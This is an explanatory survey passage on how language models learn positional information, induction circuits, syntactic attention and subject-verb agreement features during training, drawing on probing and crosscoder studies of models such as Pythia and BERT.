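Causal attention leaks enough information about position to train a good model without an explicit encoding, but adding one improved results in a comparison by Barbero and colleagues. They trained models with 2 billion parameters, with and without rotary encoding. On Wikipedia text, the model without an encoding reached a perplexity of 4.86, compared with 4.46 for the rotary model. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to guess between, so lower is better.

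They also proved that a head without a positional encoding cannot reliably attend at a fixed distance. Their counterexample is a text that repeats one token, so all its keys are identical. Ordinary text is less of a problem, because lower layers can add positional information to the vectors the head receives.

In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to the speed of learning. Token embeddings start out small and close together, and in a model without a positional encoding they stay close through all the layers. Attention is therefore nearly uniform, and they prove that the gradients that could make it favor certain positions are correspondingly small. They also measured these gradients at initialization and found them far larger in rotary models, especially in deep layers.

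Their next experiment supports this explanation. They trained a rotary model for 14,000 steps, removed the encoding, and trained it for another 2,000. The resulting model matched one that kept its rotary encoding for all 16,000 steps, and it beat one that never had an encoding. It ended with the same architecture and the same leaked signal as the weaker model, so its advantage must come from what the weights learned while the encoding was there. Position can be decoded without training, but the units that use it have to be learned, and an explicit encoding makes them much easier to learn.

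## Previous-token and induction units

The simplest unit that uses position is the previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it. It matters mostly because the induction head, which continues patterns that have already occurred in the text, depends on it. Random weights could in principle implement both heads, but that leaves open whether they ever do and how training builds the pair.

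### How the two heads work together

Suppose a text has "Lena" at position 5, "Voss" at position 6, and "Lena" again at position 40, with each word a single token. The two heads raise the probability that "Voss" comes next, as follows:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 6 attends to position 5. It adds the information that the token there is "Lena" to the residual stream at position 6. The stream then represents "Voss" in one set of directions and "the previous token is Lena" in another.
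2. In a later layer, an induction head at position 40 computes its query from the current token, "Lena". Its keys depend on the second set of directions, so they represent the token before each position. The query matches the key at position 6.
3. The induction head's value at position 6 represents "Voss", so its output raises the score of "Voss" as the next token.

Without the first step, the stream at position 6 would contain nothing about "Lena". The query could match only position 5, which holds "Lena", and copying from there would predict "Lena" again. This is why the circuit normally needs two layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) report in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads occur in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one.

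If t is the embedding of "Lena", W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices of the first head, and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices of the second, the score in step 2 is

(W_Q t) · (W_K W_O W_V t)

The circuit works only if this product is large when the same token appears on both sides and small when the tokens differ. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) checked this in the weights of a small trained transformer with two layers, one head per layer and 32 tokens. They computed such products for every pair of tokens and every pair of positions. In the first layer, the large values linked each position to the one before it. In the second, they linked each token to the first layer's retrieved copy of the same token, and nearly everything else was noise.

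The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and its output must raise that token's score.

A common measure of the first property is the prefix-matching score. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens and average the attention from each token in the second copy to the correct position in the first. A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

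### Why random weights do not produce the circuit

An untrained head is very far from focusing on one token. Suppose it can attend to 512 positions, and all their scores are equal except for one that is higher by s. That position receives a share of

e^s / (e^s + 511)

of the attention. To reach one half, s must be ln 511, or about 6.2.

With the corrected variance of 0.094, the scores in the random transformer of Chi and colleagues have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the required lead is about 20 standard deviations. Extreme scores are more common than in a Gaussian distribution because the scores are sums of products of Gaussian numbers, but the chance of such a lead for any given pair of positions is still below one in 10⁴⁰. A previous-token head needs this lead at almost every position.

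The calculation assumes that the weights are independent, have a mean of zero, and are as small as those in GPT models, and that layer normalization has scaled the inputs to a standard size. Rotary encodings do not change the result, because rotating a random query leaves its distribution unchanged.

Attention scores grow with the square of the weights, so weights three times as large would give scores nine times as large. The standard deviation of the scores would then be about 2.8, and a single token would sometimes receive half of a head's attention by chance. Re-randomized models copy the variance of trained weights, which may well exceed the initial variance, so the calculation does not cover them.

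Even a head with strong attention would be a previous-token head only if it consistently attended to the previous token. If a head attended to one of 50 tokens at random at each of 50 positions, the chance of it attending to the right one at half the positions or more would be below one in 10²⁸. But all positions share the same weights, so these choices are not independent. The reliable check is to measure the attention of every head in the re-randomized model.

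The frozen random transformers that learned to look up values by their markers also depended on training, which had adapted their embeddings. If the embeddings are random too, nothing makes a token's query match the trace that an earlier occurrence of that token left at the next position.

### The sudden appearance of induction heads

Olsson and colleagues gave the first detailed account of how induction heads form. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. They also measured in-context learning, which they define as later tokens in a text being easier to predict than earlier ones. Their score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a more negative score means more in-context learning.

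Early in training, every language model with more than one layer went through a short phase in which induction heads formed, the model gained most of its in-context learning ability, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change.

They propose that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, even in large models. For this to be true, the heads must do more than copy exact repetitions. They would also have to complete approximate patterns, in which the earlier tokens only resemble the current ones. Olsson and colleagues found heads that behave this way, and they rate their evidence as follows:

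| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The clearest causal evidence is that switching off the induction heads of a small trained model greatly reduces its in-context learning. In another experiment, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture in a way that affected whether and when induction heads could form, and the gain in in-context learning changed correspondingly. This is stronger evidence than the two appearing at the same time, but the change to the architecture could have affected both for some other reason.

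For large models, the evidence is mainly timing, examples of individual heads, and the similarity between small and large models. Many things change during the same short phase, so timing alone cannot separate the effect of induction heads from that of other units. Aoyama and colleagues cite later work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that a different set of heads is responsible when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. This is a narrower ability than the one Olsson and colleagues measured, so both findings could be right.

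The dispute is about what induction heads contribute. It does not affect the evidence that they are initially absent and form over a short period during training.

### Why features appear later than heads

Ge and colleagues also looked for previous-token and induction units among the 32,768 features of their crosscoder for the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B. They used fixed rules rather than written descriptions, and applied the rules to the 20 passages that activate each feature most strongly.

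A feature counts as a previous-token feature if it is active on many different tokens that usually follow the same token. The most common preceding token must account for over 80 percent of the cases where the feature is active, and the most common token it is active on must account for under 30 percent. A feature that is active on whatever follows "of" would qualify. A previous-token head adds this kind of information to the residual stream.

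An induction feature must be active on the second A in a passage of the form A B … A B, but not on the first. The top passages must contain at least 20 such cases. The condition on the first A excludes features that are active whenever A comes before B.

Previous-token features appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues consider this order consistent with how induction heads depend on previous-token heads. But the dates are surprisingly late. According to Aoyama and colleagues, earlier literature found that induction heads form between 64 million and 3 billion tokens of training. In Pythia, 3 billion tokens is about step 1,430.

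Aoyama and colleagues also fitted a formula for the start of the process. For Pythia's batch size and context length, it gives a date near step 390:

| Unit | Model | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, predicted start | Pythia, all sizes | About 390 | 0.8 billion |
| Previous-token features | Pythia-6.9B | 1,000–5,000 | 2–10 billion |
| A feature for repeated text | Pythia-160M | From about 2,000 | From 4 billion |
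| Induction features | Pythia-6.9B | Mostly 10,000–100,000 | 21–210 billion |

Even the previous-token features appear later than the predicted start of the induction heads. Induction heads need information about previous tokens to work, so the dates when these features appear cannot be when the circuit first forms.

Part of the gap arises because the two methods date different moments. Aoyama and colleagues date the point where the highest prefix-matching score of any head in the model starts to climb, so a weak head in any layer is enough. A crosscoder feature has to be strong in one particular layer, on ordinary text, and selective enough to satisfy the rule.

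Dictionaries can also divide one unit into several features that follow each other in time. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that are active on long stretches of repeated text and contribute to induction. Each exists during only one part of training, then another abruptly replaces it. Almost exactly one of these features is active at every checkpoint after step 2,000, so the model represents repeated text continuously from then on. Dating only the last feature would wrongly suggest that the representation formed much later.

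The number of such features grew with the size of the dictionary. This makes splitting a less certain explanation for Pythia-6.9B, whose dictionary has only 8 features per dimension, compared with 128 in the largest dictionary for Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues suggest that splitting happens because a feature's activation pattern becomes more refined during training. If so, the late induction features mark improvements to an ability the model gained early in training. Measuring prefix matching and feature strength at the same checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B would test this directly.

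### What theory says about the order

Two mathematical studies describe how gradient descent builds the circuit, and they start from very different assumptions about the untrained network.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, study a transformer with two attention layers and a feed-forward network between them. Each training sequence follows its own randomly drawn rules, under which a token depends on certain earlier ones, such as the previous two. The model has to work out the rules from the sequence itself. Chen and colleagues prove that training leads to a generalized induction head, which looks for earlier places where the relevant preceding tokens were the same and predicts whatever followed them. It develops in three stages:

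1. The feed-forward network selects which of the preceding tokens to compare. The best selection comes to dominate the others exponentially fast.
2. Each relevant head in the first layer concentrates on one preceding position. The attention that goes elsewhere shrinks polynomially, roughly in inverse proportion to time.
3. The second attention layer becomes more and more selective in favoring exact matches. Its growth is fast at first and then slows down, and Chen and colleagues describe this stage as logarithmically slow.

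For the proof, they train only one part of the network in each stage. They argue that the stages would separate anyway because the rates are so different, and report similar results from experiments that trained all parts together.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires each head in the first layer to favor its own preceding position from the start of training. With three heads and three positions, as in the simulation by Chen and colleagues, their formula implies that each head starts with almost 99 percent of its attention on that position, which is much more than the slight break in symmetry between heads that they describe. The theorem therefore largely assumes that previous-token heads already exist, and explains how training combines them into an induction circuit.

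Muşat and colleagues start with all weights at zero, so every head spreads its attention evenly. Their model sees N pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and has to give the matching label. They prove that, under some symmetry assumptions about the data, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. In their experiments only three of these mattered:

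- α, how strongly each label attends to the item before it. This is the previous-token head.
- β, how strongly the final item attends to labels whose preceding item matches it. This is the matching step of the induction head.
- γ, how strongly the output copies what the second layer has retrieved.

When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three numbers to change, the circuit formed in much the same way, and even slightly faster.

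In a simplified case where the final item always belongs to the last pair, γ provably passes one half first, then β, then α, even though the other steps depend on α. At the start, the second layer returns an average of the whole sequence. That average contains a little of the correct label, so copying it is better than predicting nothing, and γ grows.

Once γ has grown, the model can improve by attending to the correct label. It can already do this slightly, because the first layer spreads its attention evenly and so gives every label a faint copy of all the items before it. With 10 pairs, the last label is at position 20, so its own item makes up 5 percent of the average there, while earlier labels contain none of that item. This signal is weak, but it favors the correct label enough for β to grow. Once both β and γ have grown, sharper attention in the first layer helps a great deal, and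 α rises quickly.

The induction head therefore depends on information about the previous token, but it can start forming before a previous-token head is fully formed. Causal averaging gives any untrained transformer a faint version of that information, along with a faint signal of position. This partly supports the view that training strengthens what random networks already compute. But the faint previous-token signal comes from the architecture and is the same in every head, so it gives no head an advantage.

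It is unknown whether large language models follow this order. The proof covers a simplified model that has no MLPs and puts each layer's output in a separate part of the vector instead of adding it to the residual stream. In language models, previous-token heads are also useful for other reasons, such as learning which pairs of tokens are common phrases, so they may form before any other part of the model can use them for induction.

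### What determines the timing

Aoyama and colleagues looked for the answer by training small GPT-2 models on a billion tokens of web text. Most of these models had two layers and 50 million parameters, and the rest had 125 or 350 million. They varied the batch size B, the number of sequences in each update, and the context length C, the number of tokens in each sequence. After adding six Pythia models, they fitted a formula for the update at which induction heads start to form:

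U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size makes induction heads start forming after 23 percent fewer updates, and doubling the context length makes them start after 35 percent fewer. But each update then covers twice as many tokens, so by that point the model has processed 55 percent more text in the first case and 30 percent more in the second. Induction heads can therefore form earlier in one model than in another when measured in updates, but later when measured in tokens.

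Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed, between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Larger models have many more heads that could become induction heads by chance. If formation depended on one head being unusually suitable at initialization, we would expect induction heads to form sooner in larger models.

The formula's predictions correlate at 0.986 with the observed dates in tokens. This correlation overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is U × B × C and the known values of B and C enter both the prediction and the observation. A better test is predicting the update number for models that were not used to fit the formula, where it usually explains 80 to 90 percent of the variance, which is still good. The formula has no term for the learning rate, which was the same in all the GPT-2 models, so it may not hold for models trained with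 a different one.

The effect of context length seems to contradict a proof by Muşat and colleagues that the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the number of pairs in the context, so that going from 10 pairs to 20 would make it take four times as long. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with earlier work on recall tasks. They explain that a longer context makes the right token harder to find among the others, but also provides more tokens per update and, in natural text, more repetitions to learn from. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, the model makes only one prediction per sequence, however long the sequence is, so a longer context makes the task harder without giving the model more predictions to learn from.

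Repetition in the training text affects whether induction heads form and how fast they develop. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens, keeping batch size and context length fixed. More repetition made the prefix-matching score climb more steeply. When only 30 percent of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. They conclude that repetition does not change when the heads start to form, but this is less certain, because the correlation between repetition and an earlier start was fairly strong (−0.64) and the set of models was small, so the result did not reach significance.

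To find out what kind of repetition matters, they generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web text and controlled two quantities:

- Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, which was followed by some other token B.
- Reliability is how often B then follows A again.

Sixty models were trained on different combinations of frequency and reliability. At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed whenever reliability was 0.3 or more. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even when frequency was 0.9. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeated pairs as the reverse, yet only the first produced induction heads. Whether induction heads form evidently depends less on the number of repetitions than on how often copying gives the right answer.

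Reliable repetition was not enough either. In an experiment with artificial languages, Aoyama and colleagues drew each token independently of the one before, apart from the repetitions they inserted. No head reached a high prefix-matching score, even when the frequency and reliability of repetition were both 0.9, although other measures showed partial copying behavior.

A trained induction head contains no facts about any language, and it works on random tokens as well as on English. In this respect it resembles a previous-token head. But the same architecture never develops an induction head if the statistics of the training data don't make one useful.

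## Syntactic units

Probes can read parts of speech from untrained networks almost as accurately as from trained ones, even though we would not expect an untrained network to have a unit for plural nouns or for the subject of a sentence. Such units, unlike induction heads, depend on the grammar of a particular language.

### Grammar probes on untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained and untrained LSTMs. The untrained networks had random word embeddings as well as random layers. For each word, a nonlinear probe received the hidden state and predicted one of two labels:

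- The part of speech, with 45 possible tags such as "plural noun" or "past-tense verb".
- The supertag, with 1,327 possible tags that also specify what the word combines with. A verb that needs an object, for example, has a different supertag from one that does not.

The table shows accuracy in percent for the better of the two LSTM layers. The trained network is a language model that had processed 63 million sentences. The probes were trained on all, a tenth or a hundredth of about 50,000 labeled sentences of newspaper text. The baseline gave every word its most common tag in the probe's training sentences.

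| Share of labeled sentences | Part of speech: baseline | Untrained | Trained | Supertag: baseline | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

The baseline is already high because most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A random embedding gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which tag usually goes with which vector. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb without using information about its role in the sentence.

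When the probe is trained on all the labeled sentences, the untrained network beats the baseline because its layers mix information about neighboring words into each word's hidden state. The hidden state for "walk" is different in "they walk" and "the walk", and a probe with enough examples can memorize which combinations go with which tag. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify a word's neighbors from its hidden state. These probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one.

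Memorizing combinations takes many examples. With 1 percent of the sentences, a probe on the untrained embeddings alone was right 79.1 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 74.5 percent after the first random layer and 68.7 percent after the second, so the mixing now made the task harder. The trained network lost only about 2 points on parts of speech. Its hidden states probably group similar words together, so that a probe can correctly label a word it hasn't seen before.

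### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures memorization directly, using a control task that assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For instance, "walk" might always be tagged as an adjective. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing individual words. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

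They used a second pair of tasks. In the real task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had one fixed target, which was either itself, the first word of the sentence or the last.

Their trained network was ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers. The untrained one had a random LSTM layer on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. The table gives accuracy in percent for the simplest probe on each task:

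| Network | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Grammatical dependency | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |

Probes for parts of speech are only 0.3 points more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained layer, but probes for the control task are 10.5 points less accurate there. A probe on the second layer therefore has less access to the identity of individual words and must get its part-of-speech accuracy from something else. Hewitt and Liang conclude that it relies on properties that emerged in training.

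Probing results also depend on the choice of probe. On ELMo's first layer, replacing the linear probe with a nonlinear one raised part-of-speech accuracy from 97.2 to 97.3 percent but raised control accuracy from 71.2 to 92.8 percent, so almost all the extra capacity went into memorization.

Selectivity is only an indirect measure of grammar. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it has only one tag in the control task, and the best possible model for that task simply memorizes each word's tag. Low control accuracy therefore shows that individual words are hard to recognize, but doesn't measure how much grammar the network represents.

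Some of these networks were also partly trained. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word embeddings, which may already group words by part of speech. *No Training Required* (2019) reports surprisingly good results from random sentence encoders, but these also used pretrained word embeddings. Zhang and Bowman's networks are the cleaner test because everything in them was random. These networks preserved the identities of words and their neighbors, and the probe learned from labeled examples which of those words were nouns and verbs.

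### Attention to grammatical neighbors

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter test, which depends only on a model's attention weights and leaves the probe almost nothing to learn. The paper studies BERT, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides.

In a dependency parse, every word except the main one has a parent, which is the word it modifies or belongs to. In "the bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "builds". Trained BERT models contain attention heads that specialize in such relations. One head may link adjectives to their nouns, and another objects to their verbs. Chen and colleagues call this specialization syntactic attention structure.

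To measure it, they take the attention weight α_ij from word i to word j and find

partner(i) = the word j with the largest max(α_ij, α_ji)

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.2 from "ugly" to "nests" and 0.7 from "nests" to "ugly". If no other word has a weight above 0.7 to or from "ugly", the head's partner for "ugly" is "nests", which is correct. Chen and colleagues choose the best head for each type of relation and calculate the unlabeled attachment score, which is the share of words whose parent these heads identify.

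The test uses the labels only to choose among BERT's 144 attention heads, so it cannot memorize a vocabulary. However, it does not fully separate syntactic heads from positional ones. English adjectives usually come right before their nouns, so a head that always attends to the previous word would identify many of these pairs.

Chen and colleagues trained BERT three times with different random seeds. The attachment score rose abruptly in a short period and then leveled off. They date such a change by the point t where the curve bends most sharply upward, which is where

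[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest. If the score is 0.1 at step 15,000, 0.1 at step 20,000 and 0.5 at step 25,000, the value at step 20,000 is 0.4. They call this point the structure onset.

A second sharp bend, which Chen and colleagues call the capabilities onset, followed in the model's grammatical ability. They measured this ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with the same sentence ending in "himself". A sentence's score is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to its tokens when each is hidden in turn, and the model is correct if the grammatical sentence scores higher. Both bends fell within a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000.

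Accuracy can make gradual progress look sudden, because an answer counts as correct only once it passes a threshold. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using attention weights and sentence probabilities directly, and both changes were still abrupt.

### Training a model without the structure

The order of the two onsets suggests that grammatical ability depends on the attention structure. To test this, Chen and colleagues changed the training objective to

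L = L_BERT + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers all pairs of words i and j with a dependency between them. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight from i to j in any head, plus the largest from j to i. A positive λ penalizes attention between these words and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. Each model was trained further on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks.

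| Training | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training made the model worse at both grammar and general prediction. Its loss of 2.02 is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 7.5 tokens, compared with 5.9 for the ordinary model. Neither onset was clearly visible in the suppressed model.

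Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. This is too strong for grammar as a whole, because the suppressed model kept about 70 percent of the ordinary model's advantage over chance on BLiMP, where chance is 0.5. They acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the same abilities.

More syntactic structure does not always improve a model. Rewarding it throughout training left BLiMP accuracy unchanged and raised the loss to 2.39, equivalent to guessing among about 11 equally likely tokens.

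The suppressed model's loss began to fall sharply around step 6,000, well before the ordinary model's steep drop. It became better at using long stretches of context before short ones, and its attention depended less on distance. Chen and colleagues infer that it was learning an alternative strategy, based on the content of distant words, that normally competes with syntactic attention.

The effect of a delay depended on when it ended. Removing the penalty after only 3,000 steps made the structure form earlier and more strongly, and slightly improved the loss, though this advantage faded with longer training. Removing it in the middle of the shift to the alternative strategy produced the worst models. When the penalty ended after that shift, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never occurred. So even a unit that normally forms in every training run can fail to form if the model has first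 learned something else that does part of the same job.

### What suppression adds to timing

As with induction heads, timing alone cannot show that syntactic attention contributes to grammar, because much else changes in the same period.

Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chen and colleagues examined 25 public BERT models that differ in their random seeds, and the attachment score correlated with neither BLiMP accuracy nor the loss. The structure could still matter if a model needs only a certain amount of it and all 25 have enough, because differences above that amount would have no effect. The rewarded models fit this explanation, since their grammar began to improve before their attachment score had leveled off.

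Deleting heads from a finished model is a causal test, but it has a different weakness. The rest of the network developed alongside those heads and may fail without them, even if the heads no longer do anything useful. Chen and colleagues compare such heads to a vestigial organ that has become entangled with the rest of the body.

A model trained under suppression has all of training to develop a substitute. If its grammar is still worse after 100,000 steps, the missing structure must have helped the model learn, unless the penalty did some other damage. That possibility is the main remaining doubt, because grammatically related words are often next to each other, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues accept that their intervention may affect something closely associated with the structure. As evidence for the structure itself, they point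 out that grammar improved after the structure appeared, even when they shifted its onset to other points in training. A useful control would penalize attention between words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated.

### Measuring a feature's effect on agreement

BERT's attention heads show which words a model connects, but not how it represents properties such as grammatical number. Bayazit and colleagues looked for these properties in the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B, using crosscoders with 16,384 features.

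The first task was to choose checkpoints between which accuracy on subject-verb agreement or the model's activations changed substantially. Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50 percent (chance) after 128 million tokens to above 90 percent after 4 billion. A smaller change around 1 billion tokens suggested that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals, as in "The octopi have", before agreement in sentences with a distracting noun, such as "The granddaughters of every customer don't". The token counts appear to assume 2 million tokens per step, which would put these three checkpoints at steps 64, 512 and 2,000. Pythia-1B therefore learned most of what this test measures in the first 1.4 percent of training.

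The decoder norm shows how strongly a checkpoint represents a feature, but not whether the feature matters for agreement. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated each feature's indirect effect, the change in the model's preference when they set the feature's strength to zero. They measured the preference as

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

and subtracted its value before the deletion from its value afterwards. Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.06 and "has" 0.02 after "The octopi", so that m is −1.1. If deleting a feature changes both probabilities to 0.04, m becomes 0 and the feature's indirect effect is 1.1. A positive effect means that the feature supports the correct verb.

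The relative indirect effect is a checkpoint's share of the total:

R_c = |IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

Bayazit and colleagues describe a Pythia feature that is active on nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". Its influence on agreement came mostly from the final checkpoint: the shares of its indirect effect at three checkpoints were 0, 0.18 and 0.82. Indirect effects of 0, 0.2 and 0.9, for example, would give these shares when divided by their total of 1.1.

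The ratio does not show how large the effects were, although Bayazit and colleagues limited this problem by examining only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. It also ignores the sign of the effects, so a feature that hurts agreement early and helps it later looks the same as one that always helps.

They estimated the effects from gradients because deleting thousands of features one at a time would take too long. To check the estimates, they deleted the top ten features individually. The rank correlation between the relative indirect effect and the measured ratio of damage at two checkpoints averaged 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. For a similar ratio based on decoder norms, the correlations were only 0.787 and 0.843. How strongly a checkpoint represents a feature is therefore a reasonable but imperfect guide to how much the feature matters there.

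### From word endings to plural nouns

The features that mattered for agreement changed during Pythia's training. These examples come from the crosscoder for 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens:

| What the feature is active on | Share at 1 billion | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
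| Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues describe this as a change from detecting specific tokens to representing grammatical categories. But the early features already help with grammar to some extent. Words ending in "-ists" are nearly always plural nouns for people, and in another of their crosscoders the matching feature raises the scores of plural verbs. A model with enough such detectors could get many sentences right without a general feature for plurals.

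Such a detector may also have two parts with different origins. Random networks have features for individual tokens, so a direction that is active on "ists" could exist at step 0. Its connection to plural verbs depends on English, so it could exist at that point only by chance. The crosscoders did not include step 0, so they cannot confirm this for any particular feature. A feature for regular plural nouns is different because it has to group thousands of words whose vectors are unrelated before training.

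The order is less regular for individual features. In one comparison of OLMo checkpoints, a feature for nouns formed from other words, such as verbs, mattered only at the earliest checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, whereas the similar feature in Pythia mattered mostly at the end. OLMo's feature responds to endings such as "-ance" and "-ion", so it may be closer to a word-ending detector than its label suggests. The researchers wrote the labels themselves and could not interpret 4 of the 24 features in the Pythia comparison above. Features from very early checkpoints were generally harder to interpret. Several late features, such as those for newlines and first names, have no obvious connection to agreement.

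Because BLOOM was trained on text in many languages, it can be used to separate grammatical categories from word forms. Bayazit and colleagues found that early in training it had separate features for particular languages, including one for the English word "that". Another feature was active on relative pronouns in several languages, among them English "who", Spanish "que" and Arabic "aladhi". These words share no token, so the feature cannot be detecting a single word form. The feature had about equal shares after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens, so some grammatical categories already extended across languages by 6 billion tokens.

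By the end of training, languages shared more of their most important agreement features, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet. The increase was not steady, since English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared slightly fewer at 55 billion tokens than at 6 billion. Hindi shared few features with the others, mostly ones for punctuation or parentheses. Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, which may require units that English does not need.

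### Features that take turns

Ge and colleagues used 32 checkpoints instead of three, so they could follow the agreement features of Pythia-160M more closely. They used sentences with a phrase between the subject and the verb, such as "The teachers near the desk are". The model has to predict the verb at "desk", a singular noun, so it needs the grammatical number of "teachers" and some sign that the phrase has ended.

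They compared each sentence x with a version x̃ in which the subject had the opposite number, and scored feature i by

[f_i(x) − f_i(x̃)] × ∂m/∂f_i

Here f_i is the feature's strength and m is the correct verb's score minus the wrong verb's score. Suppose the correct verb is "are", and a feature has strength 2 for "teachers" and 0 for "teacher". If each unit of strength adds 0.3 to m, the feature's score is 0.6. In practice, they averaged the gradient over several points between the two versions.

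Five features stood out. In order of appearance, they were:

1. Two features for plural nouns, one of them specialized in plural subjects.
2. A feature for compound subjects and for the phrases that follow a subject.
3. Two features for the end of such a phrase, one more accurate than the other.

This order makes sense if the model learns agreement from simpler sentences first. A plural-noun feature already helps in "The teachers are", where no phrase separates the subject from the verb, while an end-of-phrase feature helps little with agreement until the model also represents the subject's number. Ge and colleagues did not test this explanation, for instance by suppressing the plural features during training, as Chen and colleagues did with attention.

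Each of the three features for phrases and their endings made the largest contribution at different points in training. A model can therefore keep performing a task while the features responsible for it change. Some of this change may come from the crosscoder splitting one unit into several successive features, as with the features for repeated text.

Keeping only a few tens of the highest-ranked features recovered the model's performance on agreement, so this small group was close to sufficient as well as necessary. However, the ranking averaged each feature's score over all checkpoints, so a feature that was important only briefly could have ranked too low to be included.

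### How number works in a finished model

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe what these units eventually do. They fitted SAEs to the parts of the fully trained Pythia-70M and traced how number gets from the subject to the verb in prompts such as "the men in the park". They found three kinds of feature along the way:

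1. A "plural noun" feature marks the word "men".
2. A "plural matrix subject" feature marks it as the subject of the main clause.
3. A "generate a plural verb" feature raises the scores of verbs such as "are", "do" and "have".

When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed these features from plural subjects, the model produced singular verbs. Adding them to singular subjects made it produce plural verbs. Pythia-70M also has features that activate on plural nouns, but altering them does not affect the verb, so a feature's label alone does not show that it takes part in agreement.

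The corresponding features for singular nouns and verbs were less effective. From this, Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model's representation of number is privative, meaning it marks plurals and treats everything else as singular. A binary representation would mark both, for example with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The results were similar in the larger models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

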